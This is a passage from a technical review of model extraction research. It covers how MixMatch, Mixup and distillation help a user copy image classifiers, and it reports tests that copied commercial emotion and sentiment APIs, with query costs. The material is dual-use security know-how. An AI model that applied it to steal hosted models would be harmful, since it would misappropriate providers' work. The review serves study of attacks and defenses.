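Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch to copy two classifiers, one for SVHN house numbers with 97.36% accuracy and one for CIFAR-10 with 95.75%. Both were WideResNet-28-2s, fairly small image networks. The user had all of the provider's training images (73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) but none of the labels, and queried the classifier with between 250 and 4,000 of the images. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary surrogates on the queried images alone.

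The last column of the table comes from Berthelot and colleagues, who trained with MixMatch on the same number of true labels. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Queries or labels | Ordinary surrogate: accuracy / fidelity | MixMatch surrogate: accuracy / fidelity | MixMatch with true labels: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 250 | 79.25 / 79.48 | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.22 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 96.73 |
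| SVHN | 4,000 | 94.25 / 94.71 | 97.07 / 97.61 | 97.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.35 / 53.61 | 87.98 / 88.79 | 88.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 86.51 / 87.37 | 93.29 / 93.99 | 93.76 |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries made a better copy than ordinary training with 4,000. The advantage shrinks with more queries. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch added 35 points of fidelity at 250 queries and just under 7 at 4,000.

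The last column is a rough version of the control needed to test the sceptical argument. Training on the provider's answers never beat training on true labels by more than 0.14 points, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse. That isn't surprising when the queries are the provider's own training images. The large set of unlabelled images is what made these copies so cheap. At four cents a label, someone who already had the 50,000 images could have paid people $10 to label 250 of them and trained a classifier just as good.

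The count of 250 also excludes the 5,000 labelled examples that Berthelot and colleagues used to choose the method's settings. A user copying a CIFAR-10 classifier can reuse the published settings, but on an unfamiliar task they might have to use queries for tuning.

Jagielski and colleagues did compare the provider's answers with true labels on a larger task, and there the provider's answers helped the surrogate more. The provider's model had learned from a billion Instagram pictures and classified 84.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The user had ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs and queried the model on a tenth of them. The surrogate learned from the remaining photographs by predicting how far the researchers had rotated each one, rather than through MixMatch.

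With true labels, the surrogate's accuracy was 61.2% without the unanswered photographs and 62.5% with them. Replacing the true labels, which are publicly available, with the provider's probabilities raised it to 64.5%, presumably because the probabilities reflected a far larger collection of pictures. The advantage remained when the provider returned only the five most likely classes.

### How much of the gain comes from Mixup?

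Unlike the ordinary surrogates, the MixMatch surrogates also train on the unanswered images and use guessed labels, sharpening and Mixup. Berthelot and colleagues removed or changed these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10, using true labels. The table gives the resulting error rates in per cent.

| Version of MixMatch | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.80 | 6.00 |
| No Mixup | 39.11 | 10.97 |
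| Mixup on labelled images only | 32.16 | 9.22 |
| Mixup on unlabelled images only | 12.35 | 6.83 |
| Mixup within each group, never across | 12.26 | 6.50 |
| No sharpening | 27.83 | 10.59 |
| One altered copy of each image for guessing | 17.09 | 8.06 |

Removing Mixup raised the error most, by 27 points at 250 labels and 5 at 4,000. Berthelot and colleagues separately tested Mixup on labelled and unlabelled images without sharpening or averaging, and the error at 250 labels was 47.43%. Neither Mixup nor the rest of the method got below 39% without the other, so Mixup can't be credited with a fixed share of the gain.

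In the same table, blending only the unlabelled images gave nearly all of Mixup's benefit at 250 labels, while blending only the labelled ones gave about a quarter. This suggests that a user copying a classifier would gain much more from blending images they haven't sent to it than from blending images it has already labelled.

None of the extraction papers cited here isolates the effect of Mixup in this way. The closest evidence is this ablation, which measures error against true labels rather than fidelity. Its results probably apply to the CIFAR-10 copy, where the provider's answers were close to the true labels and fidelity stayed within a point of accuracy. They are much weaker evidence when the provider's model makes many mistakes.

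Mixup may not be necessary for learning from unlabelled images, either. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) describes FixMatch, a simpler successor to MixMatch that performs better. FixMatch trains the model to give a heavily altered copy of an image the label it predicted for a lightly altered copy.

### Later copies from hard labels

Two later groups used MixMatch when the provider's model returned only hard labels. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, also replaced the provider's training images with test-set images as queries. With 8,000 queries, their surrogate of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 91.7% accuracy and 92.2% fidelity. On SVHN, the surrogate reached 97.2% accuracy and 97.4% fidelity, and was a percentage point more accurate than the classifier it copied.

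Their ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogate reached only 65.7% accuracy with 9,000 queries, but its 26-point gap from the MixMatch surrogate overstates what MixMatch contributed. Jagielski and colleagues got 86.51% from an ordinary surrogate with fewer than half as many queries, so poor training probably explains much of the gap. The source of the unlabeled images is also unclear. The queried and unlabeled images were supposed to come from the test set in equal numbers, but CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000 images, too few for 9,000 of each.

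In *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)*, Sanyal, Hung and colleagues (2023) show how lower accuracy in the provider's model affects copying. They deliberately undertrained three CIFAR-10 classifiers, then copied each one into a ResNet-50 surrogate using 4,000 hard labels.

| Provider's model | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 92.00% | 87.13% |
| ResNet-101 | 88.98% | 78.48% |
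| MobileNetV3-small | 67.29% | 64.63% |

The ResNet-101 classifier was less than 80% accurate, so its surrogate was at least nine percentage points more accurate. The two still gave different labels to more than a fifth of the test images.

MixMatch may have caused some of this. When the provider's model mislabels one horse among many correctly labelled ones, averaging, sharpening and blending tend to pull the surrogate towards the majority label. Another possible explanation is that the user saw few errors to copy, because the queries came from CIFAR-10's training images. A surrogate trained without MixMatch would help to separate the two explanations, but Sanyal and colleagues don't report one.

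### Randomness and the limit on fidelity

Randomness in training limits fidelity regardless of the method. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment of Jagielski and colleagues, copies trained on the same answers agreed with one another on 93.4% of test images. Fixing only the starting weights or only the order of the data did not raise agreement. Fixing both made little difference on ordinary images but raised agreement by 6.5 points on adversarial examples and 5.5 points on random noise. The copies agreed most often on typical pictures of a class.

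From this, the researchers conclude that even a user with the provider's exact training set can't exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. The measurement alone supports a looser limit. Two copies can disagree on an image only if at least one of them also disagrees with the provider's model. If the copies have an average fidelity of $F$, then

$$1-0.934 \;\le\; 2(1-F), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F \le 0.967.$$

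Getting from 96.7% down to 93.4% requires assuming that the provider's model differs from each copy as much as the copies differ from one another. That is reasonable if the provider's model came from the same random training process as the copies.

Copies of other classifiers have exceeded 93.4% fidelity, which *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cites as the maximum reached by a user who has the training data and settings. The MixMatch copy of the SVHN classifier reached 97.61% in the same paper that reported the 93.4% figure, and the best CIFAR-10 copy in *Attackers Can Do Better* reached 96.84%.

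### Students that learn from blends in ordinary distillation

Distillation research includes comparisons of training with and without Mixup, which extraction research lacks, but the labels come from a different source. The owner of a teacher model can run it as often as they like, so researchers usually label each blended input with the teacher's actual output, as in Active Mixup, rather than with a blend of earlier outputs and guessed labels, as in MixMatch.

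In *SuperMix*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020) made 500,000 blends from CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and trained students on the teacher's hard labels for them. They compared this with ordinary distillation, which uses soft labels on the original images, and with training on hard labels for unrelated ImageNet photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of their thirteen teacher-student pairs.

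| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student without a teacher | Ordinary distillation | Unrelated photographs | Mixup blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 75.61 | 73.26 | 74.92 | 74.91 | 76.20 |
| VGG13, MobileNetV2 | 74.64 | 64.60 | 67.37 | 68.85 | 71.13 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV2 | 79.42 | 71.82 | 74.45 | 77.56 | 78.84 |

Blends beat unrelated photographs in all three pairs. In the Active Mixup tests, real photographs from the task were more useful than blends. Together, these results suggest that blending suitable pictures helps less than adding more of them, but more than adding unsuitable ones.

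Switching from hard to soft labels on the blends added less than half a point in each of these pairs. This supports Mosafi and colleagues' conclusion that hiding the probabilities doesn't protect a model, at least against a user who can send half a million blends. At $1 to $2 per thousand, those queries would cost $500 to $1,000.

Dabouei and colleagues also proposed a more refined way of blending, which gives the paper its name. It keeps the most recognisable parts of each picture, and it improved on plain Mixup by 0.5 to 0.7 points in the three pairs. A customer couldn't use it, because finding those parts requires the teacher's gradients (how its output responds to each pixel), and a hosted service doesn't return them.

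In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained a small MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 with four larger teachers, none of which had trained on blends. The student learned only from the teacher's soft labels. Mixup raised the student's accuracy with every teacher, from 82.83% to 86.30% with the best one and from 79.63% to 81.10% with the weakest.

They also measured how far the teacher's real answer to a blend lies from a blend of its two separate answers. With $f$ for the teacher, the gap is

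$$G(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\lambda f(x_i)+(1-\lambda)f(x_j)\,\big\|\,f(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. For the best teacher, ConvNeXt-Large, the gap averaged 2.02 and peaked at 3.65 for blends of about half and half.

A gap of 3.65 is very large. If the blended label gives horse and ship 0.5 each, the teacher could produce this gap by giving one of them 99.98% and the other 0.02%, or by giving each about 1.3% and the remaining 97% to other classes. The figure is an average over many pairs, so some blended labels will be closer to the teacher's output, but they are poor predictions of what a normally trained classifier returns.

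MixMatch surrogates train on labels of this kind and still match the provider's model on ordinary, unblended photographs. They may match it less well on inputs that lie between photographs. That would fit the tests on commercial services in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, where MixMatch generally raised fidelity at small query budgets but lowered adversarial fidelity.

Students in the 2026 study also matched their teachers less closely on blends than on real images, even though they had trained on the teachers' actual outputs for blends. The divergence between ConvNeXt-Large and its student was 0.039 on real images and 0.320 on blends; for a vision transformer and its student, it was 0.040 and 0.821. As a blend shifted from one original image to the other, the students' outputs changed more evenly than their teachers' did.

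Medina and colleagues see this as something the student learns from Mixup beyond imitating the teacher, but their evidence is incomplete. On CIFAR-100, the student was trained only to match the teacher, so a simpler explanation is that a small network can't reproduce all of a large one's abrupt switches between classes. They also don't report how far students trained without blends diverged from their teachers, and that divergence might have been even larger.

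Better imitation can't be the whole reason for the higher accuracy, though. With ResNet152V2 as the teacher, Mixup raised the student's accuracy from 81.97% to 84.10%, above the teacher's 82.57%. Medina and colleagues don't report how often student and teacher chose the same class, so it's unclear whether the more accurate students also matched their teachers' predictions more often.

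## Tests on commercial emotion and sentiment services

In the MixMatch experiments, researchers copied classifiers they had trained themselves. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* tested whether the same methods work on commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese platform Face++.

### The services and the baseline copies

The researchers built a test platform, MeBench, and used it to copy two kinds of classifier. An emotion service classifies a photograph of a face as one of seven expressions, such as calm, although Amazon's service has eight. A sentiment service labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, and Amazon's also has a "mixed" class.

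The face images came from four collections. KDEF contains posed, exaggerated expressions, RAFDB has photographs from the web, EXPW shows people at social events, and FER+ consists of tiny black-and-white pictures. For sentiment, the researchers used film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. They used 80% of each collection for queries and the rest for testing, or about 3,000 queries for FER+, 12,000 for RAFDB and 27,000 for EXPW. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) lists Microsoft's price for emotion recognition as $10 per 10,000 queries, so the EXPW queries would have cost about $27.

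The face surrogate was usually a ResNet-50 with random starting weights. The sentiment surrogates were the language models RoBERTa and XLNet. The paper describes random starting weights as its default for text too, but its main sentiment results match those it reports for pretrained networks.

The table gives fidelity, in per cent, when the queries and the test data came from the same collection.

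| Collection | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (faces) | 77.78 | – | 73.61 |
| RAFDB (faces) | 63.53 | 85.01 | 66.76 |
| EXPW (faces) | 71.09 | 84.31 | 68.40 |
| FER+ (faces) | 63.20 | 80.36 | 64.29 |
| IMDB (text) | 84.30 | 86.35 | – |
| Yelp (text) | 90.88 | 92.18 | – |

The paper's text gives 83.98% for Microsoft on RAFDB, but its table lists that figure for a surrogate trained on EXPW and tested on RAFDB. Other tables give 84.35% for the RAFDB surrogate. By either figure, the Microsoft copy was about 20 points more faithful than the Amazon copy. The researchers suggest that Amazon's extra class, unknown training data, and processing of images and scores could all contribute to the gap.

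Among the copies of Amazon's emotion service, the KDEF copy had the highest fidelity but the lowest accuracy, so it had learned many answers that differ from KDEF's labels.

The surrogates also worked best on photographs like the ones the user had sent. The KDEF surrogate agreed with Amazon on 77.78% of posed faces but on 33.64% of the RAFDB photographs. The EXPW surrogates, which were trained on many more everyday photographs, did much better on other collections. One of them matched Microsoft on 83.13% of FER+ photographs, more than the surrogate trained on FER+.

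### How old the measurements are

The researchers collected answers in 2023 from Amazon, Face++ and Google for faces, and from Amazon and Microsoft for text. Microsoft was closing its facial emotion service by then. It had announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire features that claim to infer emotional states, and it gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

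The Microsoft emotion results are probably older than the others. The paper lists no 2023 data for that service, but it uses HAPI, a public record of answers that Chen and colleagues collected from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. HAPI includes Microsoft's answers for RAFDB, EXPW and FER+. It doesn't include KDEF, the only face dataset for which the paper reports no Microsoft result.

If the Microsoft surrogates were trained on answers from HAPI, they learned from less detailed answers than the Amazon surrogates did, because HAPI stores only the top class and its score. Comparing 85% with 63.5% would then also mean comparing results based on recorded answers from one period with results based on live answers from another.

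Amazon still offers both of its services. Its cloud division, AWS, closed several features of the text service to new customers from 30 April 2026, but not sentiment analysis (AWS, 2026). In the image service, AWS closes only streaming video and bulk image analysis to new customers and leaves the other features unchanged (*Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*).

### Cropping and resizing

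Before the main tests, the researchers checked whether ordinary augmentation, such as random cropping and resizing, helps a surrogate learn from faces. Unlike Mixup, it alters one picture at a time and keeps its label. The table shows the change in fidelity in percentage points.

| Service | KDEF | RAFDB | EXPW | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +0.49 | −0.98 | −1.23 | +1.99 |
| Microsoft | – | +1.23 | +2.12 | +4.12 |
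| Face++ | +2.12 | +1.78 | +1.97 | +0.45 |

Fidelity rose in nine of the eleven cases, and the average gain across all eleven was 1.28 points. The researchers then used augmentation by default in the face experiments, so the ordinary surrogates they compared with MixMatch should already have benefited from it.

### MixMatch against Microsoft and Amazon

The researchers sent queries in batches of 64 and tried MixMatch with 4 to 128 batches. Each cell gives the percentage for the ordinary surrogate, then for the MixMatch surrogate. The last column gives adversarial fidelity, which the paper reports only for Amazon in this test.

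| Queries | Microsoft, RAFDB | Microsoft, EXPW | Amazon, FER+ | Amazon, FER+, adversarial fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 68.94 / 70.25 | 70.25 / 72.41 | 41.41 / 49.73 | 18.16 / 16.62 |
| 512 | 73.80 / 75.01 | 73.42 / 74.88 | 48.09 / 55.39 | 16.49 / 16.05 |
| 1,024 | 77.36 / 78.67 | 76.98 / 77.65 | 53.84 / 59.20 | 17.26 / 16.07 |
| 2,048 | 79.43 / 80.62 | 78.45 / 80.05 | 59.66 / 62.32 | 18.59 / 15.70 |
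| 4,096 | 81.42 / 82.47 | 80.17 / 81.60 | – | – |
| 8,192 | 83.29 / 83.93 | 81.54 / 82.85 | – | – |

MixMatch raised fidelity at every budget. The average gains were 1.12 points on RAFDB and 1.44 on EXPW against Microsoft, and 5.91 points against Amazon. The researchers didn't test MixMatch's parts separately, so Mixup's share of these gains is unknown.

Against Amazon, MixMatch helped about as much as doubling the number of queries. With 512 queries it beat the ordinary surrogate with 1,024, and with 1,024 it came within half a point of the ordinary surrogate with 2,048. MixMatch helped much less against Microsoft. On RAFDB, it raised fidelity by 1.31 points at 256 queries, while increasing the ordinary surrogate's queries from 256 to 512 raised fidelity by 4.86 points. The extra 256 queries would have cost about 26 cents, so few users would need MixMatch to save money here.

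Adversarial fidelity fell at all four query budgets, but the evidence for a real drop is weak. At 512 and 1,024 queries, the differences of 0.44 and 1.19 points were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The differences were clearer at 256 and 2,048. All of the scores were also low, as none of these surrogates matched Amazon's output on more than 19% of the altered photographs, and random guessing among eight classes would match it on 12.5%.

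### Does smoothing explain the drop?

The researchers think MixMatch lowers adversarial fidelity because blending smooths the surrogate's class boundaries. A smoother boundary can fit most ordinary photographs while missing the sharp bends in the provider's boundary, and adversarial examples would fall near those bends. The researchers didn't measure the boundaries to check this.

A separate study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, casts doubt on the explanation. They trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 with and without Mixup and used them to make adversarial examples. Mixup made these examples much less effective. With changes of up to about 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, examples from surrogates trained without Mixup fooled a separate ResNet-50 79.9% of the time. The rate fell to 57.1% when Mixup blended 10% of the surrogate's training images, and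 to 31.3% when it blended 90%.

The study then measured two properties that could explain the fall. One was smoothness, meaning how slowly the surrogate's gradient changes near a photograph. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels make the model's error grow fastest. The other was gradient similarity, which compares the surrogate's gradient with the target's. With $\ell_g$ and $\ell_f$ for the losses of the surrogate and the target, it is

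$$S(x)=\frac{\nabla_x \ell_g(x)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_f(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_g(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell_f(x)\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the same change to the pixels worsens both models' predictions fastest, and 0 means that the most damaging directions of change for the two models are unrelated.

On CIFAR-10, Mixup mostly made surrogates less smooth, the opposite of what the MeBench explanation assumes. Smoothness didn't hurt the attack either. Surrogates trained with a penalty on sharp changes in their output became smoother, and their adversarial examples fooled the ResNet-50 94.1% of the time. Mixup did reduce the similarity between the surrogate's gradients and the target's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on blends has learned from a different distribution of images and labels than the target, so the two models have different weaknesses.

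This fits the Amazon result better than smoothing does. If the surrogate and the provider's model are sensitive to different changes, they are unlikely to agree on an image altered to fool the surrogate. But the CIFAR-10 surrogates were trained on true labels with plain Mixup, and the study measured smoothness near photographs rather than the shape of class boundaries. Nobody has made the same measurements on a MixMatch copy of a commercial service.

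### Architecture, pretraining and optimiser

For faces, GoogLeNet, DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet surrogates copied Microsoft and Face++ about equally well, although GoogLeNet has 6.7 million weights and EfficientNet has 56 million. AlexNet did much worse, but not because it was too small, since it has 61 million weights. Within the ResNet family, varying the depth or width changed fidelity by less than 0.6 points against Amazon and less than 0.2 against Face++.

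Even a pretrained vision transformer did not match ResNet, and the researchers attribute this to the small amount of data. Raj and Varma made good copies using vision transformers with only 5,000 queries, but they trained only the final layer, which needs far fewer answers than training the whole network.

For text, the choice of model mattered more for Amazon's sentiment service than for Microsoft's. The base versions of XLNet and RoBERTa reached 84.50% and 78.96% fidelity to Amazon's service, but their fidelity to Microsoft's was nearly the same, at 86.19% and 86.12%. Using larger versions of the models changed these figures by about two points at most.

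Pretraining gave very large gains on film reviews but only small gains on faces, whether the starting weights came from ImageNet or VGGFace2, a large collection of face images.

| Surrogate | Amazon: random start | Amazon: pretrained | Microsoft: random start | Microsoft: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 36.39% | 84.50% | 65.78% | 86.19% |
| RoBERTa | 53.94% | 78.96% | 73.61% | 86.11% |

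A network with random weights has to learn English from the reviews before it can learn to predict the service's labels, so a large gap is plausible. But some of the gap may come from the training settings. The learning rates for text were very small, as is usual when adjusting a model already trained on English. If the random-start networks used the same rates, they may have barely trained. XLNet's 36.39% on reviews that are nearly all strongly positive or strongly negative is some evidence of this.

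The optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch, also mattered more than most choices of architecture. For Amazon's emotion service on RAFDB, Lion, Adam and AdamW gave between 62.89% and 64.15% fidelity, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave 56.06%. For Amazon's sentiment service, a RoBERTa surrogate reached 81.20% with Lion, 74.72% with AdamW and 42.93% with SGD. Each optimiser was tested at only one learning rate per task, so tuning might have narrowed these gaps. A user can try several optimisers on the same answers without sending more queries.

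### Choosing or altering the queries

The researchers also tried active learning, using a version of ActiveThief that chooses images far apart in the surrogate's internal features. They compared it with random choice 15 times, covering Microsoft on two collections and Amazon on one. Fidelity rose in only four comparisons, by at most 0.80 points, and fell by up to 1.43 points in the others. The researchers give the same explanation as *Attackers Can Do Better*, that an early surrogate is too poor to choose images well, and add that most of the query budget has been used by the time it improves.

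Adversarial queries, which are photographs altered to fool the surrogate, gave more erratic results. The researchers made them with two standard methods, PGD and CW, and compared each method with ordinary queries at set sizes of 512, 1,024 and 2,048. On FER+, both methods raised the surrogate's fidelity to Amazon's service, PGD by an average of 3.40 points and CW by 5.61. On the other three combinations of service and photo collection, fidelity rose in only one of 18 comparisons.

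Even the gains on FER+ are doubtful, because the ordinary surrogates in this test were unusually weak. At 2,048 queries, the ordinary surrogate reached 44.56%, compared with 59.66% in the MixMatch test with the same service, collection and budget. The best adversarial surrogate reached only 50.29%. The Face++ results on FER+ also look odd, because an ordinary surrogate with 512 queries reached 67.79%, more than the 64.29% reported for the whole collection.

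Adversarial queries raised adversarial fidelity in 17 of the 24 comparisons in the paper's table, and most of the changes were small. The paper nevertheless concludes that these queries raise it consistently.

### Why the gains were smaller than in the laboratory

To check their code, the researchers also copied a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained themselves. The next table compares that test with the commercial services at 2,048 queries, giving the change in fidelity from the ordinary surrogate in percentage points.

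| Method | Local CIFAR-10 classifier | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | +7.24 | +1.19 to +2.66 |
| Active learning | +5.38 | −1.43 to −0.11 |
| Adversarial queries (PGD) | +3.03 | −20.28 to +4.79 |

The same code worked better on the local classifier, so the code can't be the only cause of the poor results on the services. But the local figures are noisy. At this budget, the ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogate scored 71.98%, 68.84% and 66.78% in the three tests, a spread as large as some of the supposed gains.

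The researchers suggest that commercial models are harder to copy because they are more complex and have learned from far more data. They contrast this with the earlier MixMatch experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, which they mistakenly say used a one-layer network. Both models in those experiments were WideResNets, which have many layers.

The number of unlabelled images may matter more. In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, a user with 250 queries also had nearly 50,000 unlabelled training images, and the copy reached 88.79% fidelity. MeBench paired each batch of labelled images with an unlabelled batch of the same size. If that means a user with 256 queries had only 256 unlabelled images, MixMatch had few to learn from. MeBench's CIFAR-10 copy reached only 49.35% with 256 queries. Its ordinary surrogate was also much weaker than that of Jagielski and colleagues, at 35.05%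 against 53.61%, so MeBench's training recipe probably accounts for part of the difference.

There was also less room for improvement on faces. With 256 queries, the ordinary surrogate already matched Microsoft on 68.94% of RAFDB photographs, and using the whole collection raised this to only 84.35%. One can measure MixMatch's gain as a share of that room:

$$\frac{\text{MixMatch at 256}-\text{ordinary at 256}}{\text{ordinary with all queries}-\text{ordinary at 256}}.$$

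This figure is 9% for Microsoft on RAFDB, 16% for Microsoft on EXPW, 25% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and 38% for Amazon on FER+. By this measure, MixMatch did at least as well against Amazon as in the laboratory, and only the Microsoft results look poor.

The task may explain the remaining gap. MixMatch works best when images that look alike usually have the same label, as pictures of ships or horses do. The service can assign different emotions to two nearly identical photographs of the same person, so the labels MixMatch guesses are probably less reliable for faces.

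### Changes between 2020 and 2022

HAPI contains 1,761,417 answers from services for six tasks, including speech recognition and image tagging. Chen and colleagues sent the same inputs to the emotion and sentiment services in March 2020, February 2021 and May 2022. The MeBench researchers used only some of these answers, from the emotion services of Microsoft, Google and Face++ and from Amazon's sentiment service on IMDB.

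Because HAPI stores only the top class and its score, they had to invent the other scores. If the top class has score $c$ and there are $m$ classes, they gave each remaining class

$$\frac{1-c}{m-1}.$$

A face scored 0.70 for "happy" among seven classes would therefore get 0.05 for each of the other six. The surrogate can't learn from these labels which of the other classes the service scored highest, so these results aren't directly comparable with those from full scores.

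Most emotion services and the fidelity of their copies hardly changed between 2020 and 2021. The main exception was Microsoft on FER+. The service changed its answers for about 4% of the pictures and became 3.03 points more accurate, while the copy's fidelity rose by 5.93 points. On RAFDB and EXPW, where fewer than 1% of answers changed, fidelity rose by 1.10 and 0.38 points. The researchers suspect that an update brought Microsoft's model closer to the kind of pictures in FER+, which made its answers easier to learn.

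Amazon's sentiment service changed much more. Between 2020 and 2021, it changed its answer for 16.8% of the film reviews, although its accuracy fell by only about one point. Fidelity fell by 2.43 points that year and by 0.20 the next, when fewer than 1% of the answers changed. The researchers don't think this shows that Amazon added a defence.

These figures come from a new copy made each year. A copy kept from 2020 would have been out of date, because the service had since changed its answers to one review in six. That might not matter to a thief who only wants a working classifier, but a user who wants to predict the live service's answers would have to keep paying for new queries.

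### Rounded confidence scores

Google's emotion service gives one of five descriptions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of an exact score. The researchers imitated this with the other services by replacing each score with the midpoint of its range, so any score from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6.

| Service | KDEF | RAFDB | EXPW | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −1.54 | −2.76 | −1.98 | −0.45 |
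| Face++ | +0.43 | −0.76 | +0.31 | −0.98 |

Rounding lowered the copies' fidelity by an average of 1.68 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Face++, which is too little to protect either service. Rounded scores usually still show the most likely class and the service's approximate confidence in it. In experiments with hard labels, copies have learned well from less information.

### Other tests on live services

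*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* compares its results with those of CloudLeak, a 2020 attack on commercial services. CloudLeak's reported results against Face++ on KDEF were 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy, while the MeBench copy reached about 74% and 66%. CloudLeak's figures come from tests on synthesised pictures, so the two results don't show which copy was better.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, copied image services from Microsoft's Azure platform and from the image-recognition company Clarifai. Like MixMatch, their method uses images the user hasn't sent to the service, but it uses them before the queries, to train the surrogate on general visual features without labels. The user then sends the images for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain.

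Against Clarifai's filter for explicit images, this gave 95.1% fidelity with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. The fidelity is much higher than any result on emotions, but such a filter has few possible answers, and people rarely disagree about them as much as they do about facial expressions.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish models that a platform trains and owns from models that it trains for a customer on the customer's data. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) describes a more recent test on a customer-trained model, a digit classifier that researchers trained on MNIST through Azure and then copied using generated images and hard labels. Azure doesn't disclose the network's design. With 20,000 queries, the copy was about as accurate as one that an earlier method had made with 100,000. Although the classifier was hosted on a real service,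 digit recognition is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would copy a commercial emotion or sentiment service.

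## Mixup in the provider's training: does it make a classifier harder to copy?

Mixup often raises accuracy, so providers already have a reason to train with it. If it also made a classifier harder to copy, they would get some protection without adding a separate defense.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same classifier with and without Mixup and then extracts both. *Attackers Can Do Better* compares 44 earlier papers by the user's data, the answers returned and several other features, but not by the provider's use of augmentation. The closest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, where researchers have compared student models whose teachers were trained with and without Mixup, and from extraction tests that varied the provider's training in other ways.

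### Two opposite predictions

A surrogate can learn which classes look alike, such as cats and dogs, from the small probabilities in a soft label. Mixup chooses partners at random, so it is as likely to blend a cat with a truck as with a dog. In a network trained on such labels, the probabilities outside the top class may depend less on resemblance. A surrogate would then learn less from the network's answers, even if the network's top choice was right more often.

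Mixup might instead make a classifier easier to copy, because it limits overfitting. An overfitted classifier fits its training examples much better than new ones, partly by memorising them, and a user who lacks those examples has little chance of discovering what it memorised. In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) found that overfitted classifiers were harder to copy. They concluded that regularisation, the general name for techniques that limit overfitting, makes copying easier, although they didn't test Mixup.

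Both effects could occur together. Losing information about resemblance should matter mainly when the provider returns soft labels, because a hard label contains almost none of that information. Less overfitting could help the user with either kind of label.

### Better teachers, weaker students

Das, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Data Augmentation on Knowledge Distillation*, trained five ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of augmentation. They distilled each teacher into two smaller networks, LeNet and AlexNet, without augmenting the students' images. The augmentations included Cutout, which blanks out patches of a picture, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

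| Teacher's augmentation | Teacher | LeNet student | AlexNet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 65.2 | 76.9 |
| Cropping and flipping | 94.0 | 63.1 | 77.7 |
| Cutout | 88.0 | 64.4 | 78.5 |
| Mixup | 86.8 | 63.3 | 71.4 |
| CutMix | 95.4 | 62.1 | 72.0 |

On CIFAR-10's test images, training the teacher with Mixup raised its accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered the AlexNet student's by 5.5. CutMix also lowered the AlexNet student's accuracy, while the two methods that don't change the labels raised it slightly. The AlexNet student of the Mixup teacher also did worse on 70,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into the same ten classes, scoring 49.8% against 54.4% for the student of the plain teacher.

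LeNet lost about as much accuracy with the Mixup teacher (1.9 points) as with the teacher trained on cropped and flipped pictures (2.1 points), so this very small network may have trouble imitating a better teacher, whether or not it was trained with Mixup. On MNIST, where an AlexNet taught a LeNet, the student of the Mixup teacher was slightly more accurate than the student of the plain one (98.86% against 98.68%). The evidence that Mixup in particular harms the student therefore comes from only one student architecture, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied over repeated runs.

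Das and colleagues suggest that blending makes a teacher concentrate on features shared by a whole class and ignore the details of individual pictures. Those details would have shown the student, for example, which cats look a little like dogs. To test this, they measured how far apart the teacher's average answers for different classes lie. With $\bar p_i$ for the average probabilities on images of class $i$, and $C$ classes, the separation is

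$$S = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p_i\,\|\,\bar p_j\big).$$

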